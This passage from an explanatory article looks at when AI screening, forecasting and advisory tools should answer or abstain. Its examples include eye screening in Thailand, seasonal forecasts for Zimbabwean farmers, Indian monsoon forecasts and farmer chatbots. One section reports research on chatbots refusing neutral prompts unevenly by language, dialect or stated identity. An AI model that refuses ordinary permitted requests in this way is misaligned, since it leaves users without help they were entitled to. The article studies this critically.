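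The nurses hoped to improve their readings by comparing them with the software's. Several also wanted to use its results as evidence for doctors who, as one nurse put it, "don't believe us."

Nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so some photographs had blurs or dark areas. Beede explains that the software might label such an image "ungradable" because the flaw could hide part of the eye needed for a definite result. A clinician who knows the lighting in her clinic may be able to read the same image.

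The software therefore rejected images for poor quality, regardless of the diagnosis they suggested. A quality check catches some likely errors, but it is an imperfect substitute for calibrated confidence. It can reject a dim photograph of an eye with obvious disease and accept a sharp photograph of a condition absent from the training data.

The rejection rate is also a share of photographs, not patients. Suppose each patient had one photograph per eye and one rejection was enough to trigger a referral. If the software rejected one photograph in five at random, 36% of patients would have at least one rejected (1 − 0.8²). If a patient's two photographs always passed or failed together, the figure would be 20%. The true share of patients probably lay in between.

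### What a rejection cost

At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable photograph to an eye specialist. That meant visiting another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Even patients with good photographs sometimes waited, because the software ran on remote servers and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her patients had been there since six in the morning and she could screen only ten in the first two hours.

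Under those rules, an ungradable photograph led to the same trip as a photograph that showed serious disease. Patients who had the disease lost little, since they needed the trip anyway, but people with healthy eyes faced an unnecessary trip when they would otherwise have gone home reassured. Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed that a rejected scan showed no disease. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the picture. Editing could defeat the purpose of the check, because a brightened photograph may pass without containing any more information about the eye.

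During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patients' records and decided who needed to come in. This turned abstention into deferral, and patients no longer had to travel just because a photograph was ungradable. The reviews took some of the specialists' scarce time, but reading one photograph in five is far less work than reading all of them.

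The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Nurses know their cameras, rooms and patients, which the training data did not cover, but their skill at reading photographs varied. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor whose company develops similar software, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time, and that an AI system should fit into a process where uncertainty is discussed instead of simply rejected.

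The published accounts describe the nurses' frustration but give no ratings of trust. Nurses complained mostly about the software's refusals and delays, not its diagnoses. When it worked, they could recognise a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a person or a program read their photographs.

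The nurses could look at a rejected photograph and judge whether the refusal was sensible, whereas the Kano workers could not easily tell a useful test from a useless one. The nurses had much less chance of spotting an error in a photograph the software had accepted.

### Later trials and wider use

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the software at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave a result and a referral recommendation during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every photograph as a safeguard. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy and the regional specialists 84.8%, judged against the verdicts of other, highly trained specialists. By the same standard, both correctly cleared about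 95% of cases without sight-threatening retinopathy.

The clinics referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. Because these reasons are combined, it is unclear from the total how many people travelled only because the software had declined to grade their photographs. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, argues that such software could make large-scale screening possible at lower cost if clinics integrate it properly into their work.

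A developer can often raise a screening system's accuracy by having it reject more photographs, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many patients the system helps. According to MIT Technology Review, European and American approval standards for such tools in 2020 focused mainly on accuracy and did not require evidence that patients fared better.

*Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* describes another Thai study, in which clinics at four centres used a model to rank patients with mild or no retinopathy by their risk of getting worse, then scheduled their next screenings in that order. A wrong prediction in such a system can delay a patient's screening but does not cancel it.

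The software, which Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* calls Automated Retinal Disease Assessment, is now used well beyond the first clinics. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report over one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, with diagnoses in as little as two minutes. They don't give a rejection rate, so it's unclear how many patients left without a result.

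A quick result may also make patients more likely to seek treatment. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reports in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as the comparison group. The announcement does not name Google's software. If the gain came from hearing the result on the spot, patients whose photographs are rejected would not benefit.

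### When a system should answer

Whether a system should answer depends partly on what the user can do without it. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is right, $B$ the benefit of right advice, $H$ the harm of wrong advice and $V$ the value of the user's fallback, meaning whatever happens if the system abstains. If the user follows the advice, answering is worth $pB - (1-p)H$ on average. This is more than $V$ when

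$$p > \frac{V + H}{B + H}$$

Suppose wrong advice does four times as much harm as right advice does good, so that $B = 1$ and $H = 4$.

| Fallback | Value $V$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A good local expert | 0.5 | 90% |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 80% |
| A costly trip | −0.5 | 70% |

The worse the fallback, the less sure the system needs to be before it gives advice. The fallback has a negative value when it leaves the user worse off than no advice would, as when someone with healthy eyes loses a day's pay to learn that nothing is wrong. A clinic next door to an eye hospital and one three hours away should therefore set different thresholds, but a single quality standard gives both the same one. When specialists began reading the rejected photographs remotely, the fallback improved, which made a strict standard easier to justify.

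The fallback matters less when errors are very harmful. If wrong advice did 19 times as much harm as right advice did good, the threshold would be 92.5% when the fallback is the costly trip and 97.5% when it is the good local expert. A patient with advanced retinopathy who is told her eyes are healthy could lose her sight, so Google's caution was more reasonable than the nurses' complaints suggest. But a false alarm only causes an unnecessary trip. A fuller rule would use a separate value of $H$ for each kind of error and require more certainty to tell a patient she is healthy than to send her to a specialist.

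### An overconfident system answers too often

The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only its own confidence. In the first section's worked example, the system had 80% confidence in every answer, but only 44% of its answers to underrepresented users were right. If these users' fallback is a burdensome trip, the threshold is 70% and the system answers all their questions. Each answer then has an average value to them of −1.8 (0.44 × 1 − 0.56 × 4), compared with −0.5 for the trip. A designer who lowered the threshold to spare them the trip would have made them worse off.

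This combination is probably common, because people far from a specialist often live in places that the training data barely cover. The users with the strongest case for a low threshold may therefore also get the least reliable confidence figures.

Raising the threshold does not always help. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that abstention mostly benefited groups that the models already served well, and they worked out mathematically when it makes a group's answers worse. They assign each prediction a margin, which is positive if the prediction is right, negative if it is wrong, and further from zero the more confident the model is. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy on the remaining predictions when the curve is centred above zero, which means the group's accuracy was above 50% before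 any abstention, and lowers it when the centre is below zero.

The table applies this to the two groups in the worked example, assuming the margins have a standard deviation of 1 and the system answers only if the margin is above 1 or below −1.

| Users | Accuracy with every question answered | Share of questions answered after abstention | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered | 84% | 52% | 96% |
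| Underrepresented | 44% | 32% | 39% |

The underrepresented users get fewer answers, and a smaller share of those answers are right. This could not happen if the confidence were calibrated for their group, because more confident answers would be right more often.

### A cautious system turns away the same users

Correcting the confidence figures can create a different problem by making the system useless to underrepresented users. If the system in the worked example reported 44% confidence for underrepresented users and 84% for everyone else, and answered only when its confidence was at least 70%, it would follow its rule correctly but answer everyone else and refuse every underrepresented user.

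Refusals in real screening are less extreme but still uneven. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* describes a US programme that photographed the eyes of 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The photographs were ungradable for 6.8% of patients under 50 and 31.8% of those aged 70 or over, who made up 11% of all patients but 26% of those with ungradable photographs. The programme did not use Google's software, but older patients' photographs would probably be the most likely to fail any strict quality check.

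A system can also list possible answers instead of declining. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied such lists, known as prediction sets, in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. To build sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, a developer takes cases with known answers, records the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each, and finds the threshold that 90% of these probabilities meet. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose probability meets that threshold.

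Other researchers had proposed a fairness standard: sets should contain the right answer equally often for every group. This requires a lower level, and therefore longer sets, for groups that the model predicts badly. For example, a level of 30% for well-covered users would limit their sets to three answers, while a level of 5% for underrepresented users would allow up to 20, which may help them little more than a refusal would.

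Cresswell and colleagues gave prediction sets to people making decisions and found that the sets could lead to unequal results across groups. The inequality was larger when the sets contained the right answer equally often for every group than when the developer set one level for everyone. As with the health workers and their patients, the groups consisted of the people whose cases participants judged, not the participants.

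The researchers recommend making the sets about the same size for all groups, but sets for a badly served group will then miss the right answer more often. That may be acceptable if the person using the set can add possibilities from her own knowledge, but it is riskier if she assumes the set is complete.

### Refusals on safety grounds

A chatbot may also decline to answer because its developer trained it to avoid harmful content. The threshold rule does not cover these refusals, since the chatbot may be able to answer correctly. They also vary between groups, sometimes in unexpected ways.

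Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", and machine translations of them in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. It refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused nothing in either language. The researchers suggest that particular English words trigger GPT-5.2's refusals, because developers do most safety training in English.

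The researchers treat all 169 refusals as mistakes because the sentences were neutral. But asking what a group "tends to" do invites a stereotype, and GPT-5.2 often supplied one. A second language model, used as a judge, found stereotypes in 39% of its English completions about race and ethnicity and 51% of the Swahili ones. Swahili users would always get an answer, but the answers on this subject were worse. The comparison is rough because the translations contained errors and the judge was less accurate in Swahili on a separate test.

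Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar pattern within English. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete Wikipedia passages on gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose when the user introduced himself as Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction used features of African American English or Singapore English. Answers to the dialect prompts were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers did not recruit native speakers to write the dialect prompts, so the results show how the models react to a few markers of dialect, not to natural speech.

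Users who state their identity can also get less accurate answers. Haq and Saldías cite an earlier test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who added short user biographies to factual questions. GPT-4 and two other models gave less accurate answers, and withheld information more often, when the biography described someone who had little education, spoke weak English or lived outside the United States. A farmer who explains who she is to get better advice may therefore get worse advice or none.

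Refusals can also depend on whom a request is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) sent three models hostile requests about 41 groups. Among nationalities, the models were most likely to refuse if the target was Mexican and least likely if the target was American, Canadian or French. Such differences leave some groups less protected from abuse, but they do not affect how much advice members of those groups receive.

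Users may find it hard to tell a safety refusal from a lack of information. A patient who mentions her ethnicity and gets no answer could conclude that the chatbot has no information about her illness, or that its makers did not have people like her in mind, as some Black users concluded about voice assistants. A developer who saw that GPT-5.2 never refused a Swahili prompt might think that it served Swahili speakers better than English speakers, when its safety training may not have carried over to Swahili.

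## Forecasts and chatbots for smallholder farmers

The Thai nurses could look at a rejected photograph and judge whether the software had been too strict. A farmer who takes advice on what to plant has to wait months for the harvest, which may depend more on the rain than on the advice.

Most of the world's more than 570 million farms are family-run and smaller than two hectares, as Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) report in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*. India has fewer than one extension agent for every 750 farmers, and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. Many of these smallholders are underrepresented in several ways at once. Weather records for their areas may have gaps, farming manuals often leave out their crops, and some speak languages for which developers have little data.

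### How a probability became a certainty

Weather services began giving smallholders model-based advice long before chatbots existed. Seasonal forecasts estimate the total rainfall over the coming months. In southern Africa, these forecasts depend mainly on El Niño, an occasional warming of the Pacific Ocean that often brings drought to the region.

A strong El Niño was developing by June 1997. In September, meteorologists from across the region met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a single forecast, because competing ones had confused people in earlier years. They divided past seasons into the driest third ("below normal"), the middle third ("near normal") and the wettest third ("above normal"), and estimated the chance that the coming season would fall into each. For Zimbabwe's rains from January to March 1998, they gave a 50% chance of below normal, 35% of near normal and 15% of above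 normal. A forecaster with no information would give each category 33%.

In an article for the publisher Tudor Rose, Anthony Patt, who later worked with Zimbabwean farmers, describes what followed. The media reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, either by choice or because they could not get credit. Near-normal rain then fell, and critics accused the weather services of misleading people and reducing the harvest.

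The forecast gave a 50% chance of near-normal or above-normal rain, but many farmers took it to mean there would be no rain at all. *Global Impacts and Regional Actions*, by Buizer, Foster and Lund, lists the problems that forecasters and users identified at a review meeting in May 1998. The media had overstated the certainty of the forecast, some forecasters had been overconfident, and people had confused drought with below-normal rain, which by definition fell in a third of the seasons on record.

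Lenders made the forecast hard to ignore even for farmers who did not believe it. A bank that lends for seed and fertiliser may lose the whole loan if the crop fails but earns only interest if the crop does well, so a 50% chance of poor rain can be enough for it to refuse. A farmer who rightly expected decent rain could still be unable to plant without a loan. Patt warns in a Tudor Rose article that farmers may reject forecasts that seem to benefit bankers rather than themselves.

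It is uncertain how much of the lost harvest was due to the forecast. *Zimbabwe*, a February 1998 country report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), attributed the reduced planting to both late rains and repeated drought warnings. *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe* (Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai, 2001) found that most of the farmers surveyed had not acted on the forecast, even when they expected a dry season. These farmers said they would have changed their plans with "better information".

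The loss of trust was also uneven. Buizer and colleagues report that small farmers who had made poor decisions because of the forecasts became sceptical. But the forecast was very accurate for Namibia and Tanzania, and some farmers in the region regretted not using it. Phillips and colleagues found that farmers in Zimbabwe's drier zones believed the forecast most. It agreed best with farmers' own predictions there, and those farmers were most likely to think it had come true. Patt suggests that one perceived error can lower trust for years, and cites a similar experience in Brazil in the early 1990s.

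### What one season can show

Buizer and colleagues point out that nobody can call a probabilistic forecast correct or incorrect after one season. In a 1999 paper for the British research institute ODI, Roger Blench treats this as a weakness because no amount of rain can prove such a forecast false.

A season can still be evidence for or against the forecasters. The table compares the chances they gave for Zimbabwe with the chances someone with no information would give.

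| Rain from January to March 1998 | Chance given by the forecasters | Chance with no information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below normal | 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Near normal | 35% | 33% | 1.05 |
| Above normal | 15% | 33% | 0.45 |

Suppose a farmer initially thought it equally likely that the forecasters knew something or knew nothing. After near-normal rain, she should have been 51% sure that they knew something (1.05/2.05), so the season that damaged their reputation should barely have changed her opinion of them. But to a farmer who had heard that there would be no rain, the same season proved them wrong. The confident error arose when other people turned the forecasters' 50% into a certainty.

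The next forecast added to the doubts. According to Blench, forecasters predicted above-average rain in southern Africa for January to March 1999, but less than average fell.

Researchers can judge forecasts faster than farmers can because they can compare many places at once. Buizer and colleagues describe a team that divided southern Africa into 124 squares and checked the forecast for October to December 1997 in each, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. The forecast scored about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. This method ignores the stated probabilities, but it shows that the forecasters had some skill.

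A farmer can check forecasts only for her own area, usually once a year. Suppose forecasters name the right third 50% of the time. Over ten years, they would have a 38% chance of being right four times or fewer, while someone guessing at random would have a 21% chance of being right five times or more. Participants in the dot experiment needed several dozen trials, which would take most of a farmer's working life at one season a year.

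### Whether farmers can use probabilities

Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata tested whether farmers could understand probabilities by having almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven Zimbabwean communities bet on a modified roulette wheel. If farmers could not, weather services would have little choice but to simplify their forecasts.

In one game, half the wheel was red and half was green. A winning bet paid 2 Zimbabwean dollars on red and 3 on green, so green was always the better bet. In the first five rounds, almost everyone placed some bets on red.

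In another game, the wheel showed "good rains" and "drought", and farmers chose a crop. Maize paid 5 dollars after good rains and nothing after drought. Millet paid 3 after good rains and 2 after drought. If $p$ is the chance of good rains, the two crops pay the same on average when

$$5p = 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 50\%$. Above that, maize pays more. The farmers changed their bets over ten rounds as the researchers changed the size of the two areas. When they played the red and green game again at the end, almost half of them bet only on green. Nearly 60% of the women did so, compared with just over 30% of the men.

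The payoffs from the crop game also show what was lost when people treated the 1997 forecast as certain. The table counts below-normal rain as drought, which exaggerates the danger.

| What the farmer believes | Chance of good rains | Average payoff from maize | Average payoff from millet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 67% | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| The forecast as issued | 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| There will be no rain | 0% | 0 | 2.00 |

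With the forecast as issued, neither crop was better on average, and a cautious farmer would have favoured millet or planted both. Blench notes that African farmers have traditionally spread their risks in this way. Some in West Africa sow two or three times as the rains begin, changing the mix of varieties each time. He suggests they do this because they only partly trust their own signs of rain. Presenting a forecast as certain discourages this caution. Mistakes also cost small farms proportionately more, because they have less cash to get through a bad year.

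The games were much easier than farming because the wheel showed the true chances and farmers saw the result of each bet at once. Even so, about half did not find the best strategy in the simpler game. The results show that many farmers can learn to use probabilities with practice, but not that a single radio announcement would be enough.

### Workshops that compared the forecast with local signs

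After 1998, researchers studied why farmers did not use forecasts. *Who can eat information?* (Vogel and O'Brien, 2006) cites Patt and Gwata's 2002 study of Zimbabwe among the case studies that identified obstacles. Patt's Tudor Rose article lists six obstacles. Farmers may distrust forecasts because of past errors, or resent them for replacing local methods. The forecasts may cover too large an area to help a single village, or be hard to understand. They may arrive after farmers have bought their seed. Finally, the recommended seed may not be in the shops, or a family may have no oxen to plough with at the right time.

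Patt and his colleagues designed workshops to address most of these obstacles. From 2000 to 2004 they met once a year with about 50 farmers in each of four communities, with help from the extension service. The farmers first discussed what forecasters had predicted for the previous season, how much rain had fallen and which varieties had done best. They then described their own signs of the coming rain, including traditional ones.

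Next, the researchers presented the new official forecast, only days old, including its probabilities. They answered questions, compared it with the local signs and used local rainfall records to explain what it meant in amounts of rain. Extension agents then discussed seed varieties and planting dates. Farmers said they were more confident in the forecast after asking questions about it. They also valued the radio forecast more once they realised it was essentially the same.

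*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) reports that workshop participants were significantly more likely to use the forecasts, and that farmers who used them had better harvests. Patt's Tudor Rose article gives the details, from a survey of 495 households in 2003 and 2004 that included people who had not attended. Most workshop participants said the forecast had changed their decisions, compared with roughly 10% of those who had heard it only in other ways.

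| Year | Rain | Harvest advantage of farmers who used the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Below normal | 3.6% (not significant) |
| 2004 | Near normal | 18.7% (significant at the 90% level) |
| Both years | | 9.4% (significant at the 95% level) |

The researchers compared each farmer's harvest with that farmer's own past harvests, so a farmer who always did well would not distort the result. But farmers chose whether to use the forecast, and those who did may also have been the best able to adapt to that year's conditions, for example because they had cash for seed. The harvest figures were the farmers' own estimates. The workshops' effect on forecast use is also uncertain. In two of the four communities the participants were unusually good farmers, so the researchers could compare participants with non-participants only in the other two.

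It is hard for farmers to see from their own fields that a forecast was useful, as the dry year of 2003 shows. Forecasters had predicted normal to below-normal rain, and below-normal rain fell. Most farmers still had close to the worst harvest they could remember, and those who used the forecast did only slightly better.

The workshops have not become standard practice. According to *Flexible forecast presentation overcomes longstanding obstacles to using probabilistic seasonal forecasts* (2022), weather services in many countries still reduce the probabilities to a phrase such as "normal to above-normal" before the forecast reaches rural people. The categories also confuse people. Farmers in Zimbabwe's communal areas considered most years below normal and very few normal, while Namibian farmers counted some unusually wet years as normal. The review describes a new online format that shows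 the chance of exceeding any chosen amount of rain for areas about 4 to 5 kilometres across. Its developers have also piloted training workshops in several African countries. Like Patt's, these workshops start from what farmers remember of past seasons.

### AI forecasts of the Indian monsoon

In 2025, the Indian government texted 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon, India's main rainy season, would start. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that the forecasts gave farmers up to four weeks' notice. Farmers had previously relied largely on experience and word of mouth.

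The forecasts combined several AI models, including Google's NeuralGCM, which adds machine learning to a physical simulation of the atmosphere. The monsoon normally moves north across the country, but in 2025 it stopped for about 20 days. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) includes a map showing that the models predicted a two-week dry spell 15 days ahead. This warning is valuable because a farmer who sows after the first rain may lose the seedlings if no more rain follows.

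A forecast four weeks ahead is uncertain, however, and a text message leaves little room to explain that. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* describes working with farmers to make sure they understood the messages, and turning complex forecasts into clear guidance. Farmers need clear guidance, but this kind of simplification is how the probabilities were lost in 1997. "The rains will arrive in the second week of June" is clearer than "there are seven chances in ten that they will", but it will seem wrong three times in ten even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The programme's weekly updates may help, since a farmer who sees the expected date move can tell that it is an estimate.

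The programme seems to have increased trust. Precision Development, one of its partners, quotes a farmer who found the forecast accurate and said, "I will rely on the information shared by scientists in the future". One accurate season is a reason to trust the forecasts more, but it can also lead to too much trust, as a perfect record did in the chatbot experiments.

An error would also reach millions of people at once and could affect what lenders and traders do as well as what farmers plant. Participants at the 1998 review in southern Africa listed greater market volatility among the effects of that year's forecast. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, an article from the science news service SciDev.Net, quotes Hassanzadeh, a scientist on the project, as saying that much more will be possible in India and elsewhere "once the forecasts are properly benchmarked". Researchers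 can benchmark them without waiting decades by testing the models on many places and past years.

Before the national programme, Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in Telangana, a state in southern India. The effect of a forecast depended on how it compared with the farmer's own expectations. According to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, a forecast was "bad news" for farmers who had expected a longer growing season, and these farmers cultivated less land. The same forecast could be good news for a neighbour who had expected the rains even later.

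Planting less land is strong evidence that farmers relied on a forecast, because it is costly. Many Zimbabwean farmers planted less in 1997 and regretted it. Whether the decision was wise depended on the forecast's accuracy, which they could not check in advance.

The University of Chicago says its research found that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes. This is hard to compare with the 9.4% gain in Zimbabwe, which was in harvests, not income. If costs use up most of what a farmer earns from a crop, a modest rise in the harvest can double what is left. The university also helps produce the Indian forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.

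### Chatbots that answer farmers' questions

A forecast covers one subject, but farmers also ask about pests, fertiliser, seed and prices. Collis and colleagues describe five AI advisory tools built between 2023 and 2025 for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One is FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green. The Gates Foundation funded the work.

In the researchers' example, a woman in Embu County, Kenya, phones such a system and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. One program turns her speech into text and another translates the text into English. The system classifies the question as being about beans and dependent on the weather, so it requests a forecast. A language model then looks up planting advice in a collection of manuals and writes an answer. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she stops speaking.

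An error at any step can spoil the answer. When some Hindi speakers said "mushroom", the software transcribed it as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, so the system answered the wrong question. Two of the best translation programs sometimes translated a common spelling of the word for paddy rice as "money". A farmer who asks about mushrooms will notice if the answer is about mosquitoes, but she might not notice if the system confused two varieties of bean.

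Tools that work well separately can fail when combined. For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, teams collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recogniser then available for the language. But when they connected it to translation software, much of the meaning was lost. One likely reason is that Gikuyu writers mark certain vowels differently, which changes the translation. The tools worked well in English, Hindi and Swahili, so the farmers with the fewest other sources of advice were the hardest to serve.

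### What the agronomists' ratings leave out

To assess the advice, Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists in Kenya and India to compile 114 questions with reference answers, all in English. Some questions came from the agronomists and others from 28,896 questions users had asked the five tools. The agronomists then rated several language models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, usefulness for action and clarity.

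The agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. A language model used as a judge gave similar, sometimes slightly lower, ratings. Simpler automatic measures, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, poorly predicted the agronomists' ratings.

These ratings show that language models have a lot of farming knowledge, but not that a particular farmer gets good advice. The test used English questions, so it did not measure speech recognition or translation errors. The agronomists also judged each answer without seeing the field. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write questions with one correct answer, because the right advice depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used and what she can afford.

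A chatbot that lacks these details can only give advice that suits a typical plot. That advice may deserve a high rating and still be wrong for a farmer with an unusual plot. Collis and colleagues want future models to identify missing information and ask the farmer for it. A model that asked which crop grew there last year would show its uncertainty in a way she could act on.

Digital Green is building a much larger set of questions from more than 2.2 million farmer queries. By April 2025, reviewers had approved 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for Bihar, in English and Hindi. The organisation estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 pairs are enough for a basic standard on the main crops and languages, but that specialised advice for a diverse range of farmers needs more than 200,000. Minor crops and less widely spoken languages would therefore be covered last.

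### Trust among FarmerChat's users

*Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that 99% of 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users surveyed called the chatbot's recommendations trustworthy. 60 Decibels, a survey company, carried out the survey with Digital Green, which developed the chatbot. People who had stopped using FarmerChat may have been less likely to take part.

The survey also compared what farmers said they did with what the chatbot had told them, which makes it more informative than a trust rating. Interviewers had a list of each farmer's last three questions but not the chatbot's answers, so they could not prompt the farmer with the advice. Of the farmers surveyed, 96% remembered at least one question and 66% said they had acted on an answer. Among those who had acted, 80% described actions that matched the advice fully or partly, so roughly half of all the farmers gave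 accounts that at least partly matched the records.

This is good evidence that farmers relied on the advice, but the comparison can't show whether the advice was right, because a farmer who followed a wrong recommendation exactly would count as a full match. About 10% of users reported problems, mostly with slow performance, updates or image recognition. Users can see these faults for themselves, but hardly anyone would report a wrong fertiliser dose they couldn't recognise.

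The users also had little to compare the chatbot with. For 83% it was their first service of this kind, and 87% said they had no good alternative. Women were more likely than men to say that the chatbot had met all their farming needs (51% compared with 37%), and they reported greater trust in its information.

A wider survey by the same company, which Collis and colleagues summarise, covered more than 800 farmers who used the five tools. Satisfaction was high, but farmers who would not recommend a tool mainly cited incomplete or irrelevant information. Half of those who had not applied the advice said that they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. About a third had difficulty understanding the information, and this was more common among farmers with less schooling. About 30% of the participants had a degree or other higher education, far more than among smallholders in general,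 so the survey underrepresents the less-schooled farmers whom the tools serve worst.

### A trial in 600 Kenyan villages

Surveys of users cannot show whether a chatbot improves harvests, because nobody knows how the same farmers would have done without it. A randomised trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, should provide an answer. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, which covers about 3,000 farm households in 600 villages.

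| | No video | Short video of a local farmer |
|---|---|---|
| No FarmerChat | 150 villages | 150 villages |
| FarmerChat | 150 villages | 150 villages |

In half of the villages, staff help farmers install the app and show them how to phrase questions. In half of the villages with this help and half of those without it, farmers also see a video meant to encourage them to try new methods. Comparing the four groups will show the effect of the chatbot, the effect of the video and whether the two work better together. The researchers assigned whole villages instead of individual farmers to limit the spread of advice between groups. Collis and colleagues found that farmers often pass on what a chatbot tells them.

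The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and methods, and their ability to make decisions. The researchers will also measure production, income and food security over two seasons. The trial is due to end in March 2027 and has not yet produced results.

The trial compares villages with and without the chatbot. The two groups will have similar weather on average, so a difference in their harvests can be attributed to the chatbot, which a single farmer couldn't establish alone. But an average gain could hide losses among farmers with unusual soils or minor crops, and a farmer in the trial still won't learn whether a particular piece of advice was right.

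### Bad advice or bad luck

Suppose a farmer's harvest varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and bad advice lowers it by 10%. If good and bad years follow no pattern, her harvest after taking the bad advice will still be better than the previous year's 41% of the time. Good advice that raises the harvest by 10% will be followed by a worse harvest just as often, so if she judges advice by comparing one year with the last, she will be wrong about 41% of the time.

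Advice on pests and diseases is also hard to judge by its results. Farmers ask for help when a crop is already in trouble, so it may do badly whatever they do. It may also recover on its own, and the farmer may then credit a useless spray. A farmer who could afford only half the recommended fertiliser cannot tell whether the advice failed or she used too little.

Trust can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of advice. Zimbabwe's weather services lost credibility when people saw good rain falling on empty fields, although that season was almost no evidence against the forecast. A chatbot that recommends too much fertiliser may keep its users' trust for years because nobody sees the money they could have saved. Similarly, students who got no feedback kept trusting the chatbot that was always wrong.

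Farmers can judge advice better by following it on only half of a field. Both halves get the same rain, so the difference between them is better evidence of whether the advice works. If other causes make the two halves differ with a standard deviation of only 10%, a farmer testing the same bad advice would be misled 16% of the time instead of 41%. This works for advice on seed or fertiliser but not for a rain forecast, and pests can spread from one half to the other.

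Farmers can also compare results, as they did at the start of each workshop in Zimbabwe. Fifty farmers who had planted different varieties in the same season could learn more in an afternoon than one could alone in several years. The extension agents who joined them knew the local soils and could suggest other reasons for a poor harvest. But with one agent for every 1,000 farmers, few villages could hold such meetings regularly. An agent could reach more people if a chatbot handled routine questions and passed on only the difficult ones, as the chatbot for Indian health workers does.

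## A chatbot for Indian health workers that passes questions to nurses

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. It answers from documents that doctors have vetted. When the documents hold no answer, it replies "I don't know", sends the question to several nurse-midwives, and returns their combined answer to the worker. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASHABot* how Microsoft researchers built it with the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby and tried it with 20 workers and 15 nurse-midwives.

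India has nearly a million of these workers, called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). Each serves about 1,000 people, mainly helping with pregnancy, childbirth and child health. They get three or four weeks of initial training, and the government pays them by the task. Nurse-midwives with 18 months of training supervise them. One or two of these nurses cover four or five villages, and each worker typically meets her supervisor once a week.

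The workers used the bot in Hindi, which researchers usually class as a high-resource language. But 16 of the 18 workers interviewed also spoke Mewari, a regional language, and the speech software sometimes failed on regional dialects. Many of the workers' questions concerned Indian health programmes and products, which a general-purpose model may have little information about.

### How the bot chose which questions to pass on

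For each question, the system searched its documents and gave the relevant passages to OpenAI's GPT-4, which used them to write an answer. If the passages did not contain an answer, the bot abstained. This rule mainly tests whether the documents cover a question, whereas the threshold in the eye-screening section depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

How well this kind of abstention works depends on the documents. The researchers began with the government's seven-part training manual for ASHAs. When Khushi Baby tried 197 common questions, the bot could not answer 76 of them, so the team added more documents.

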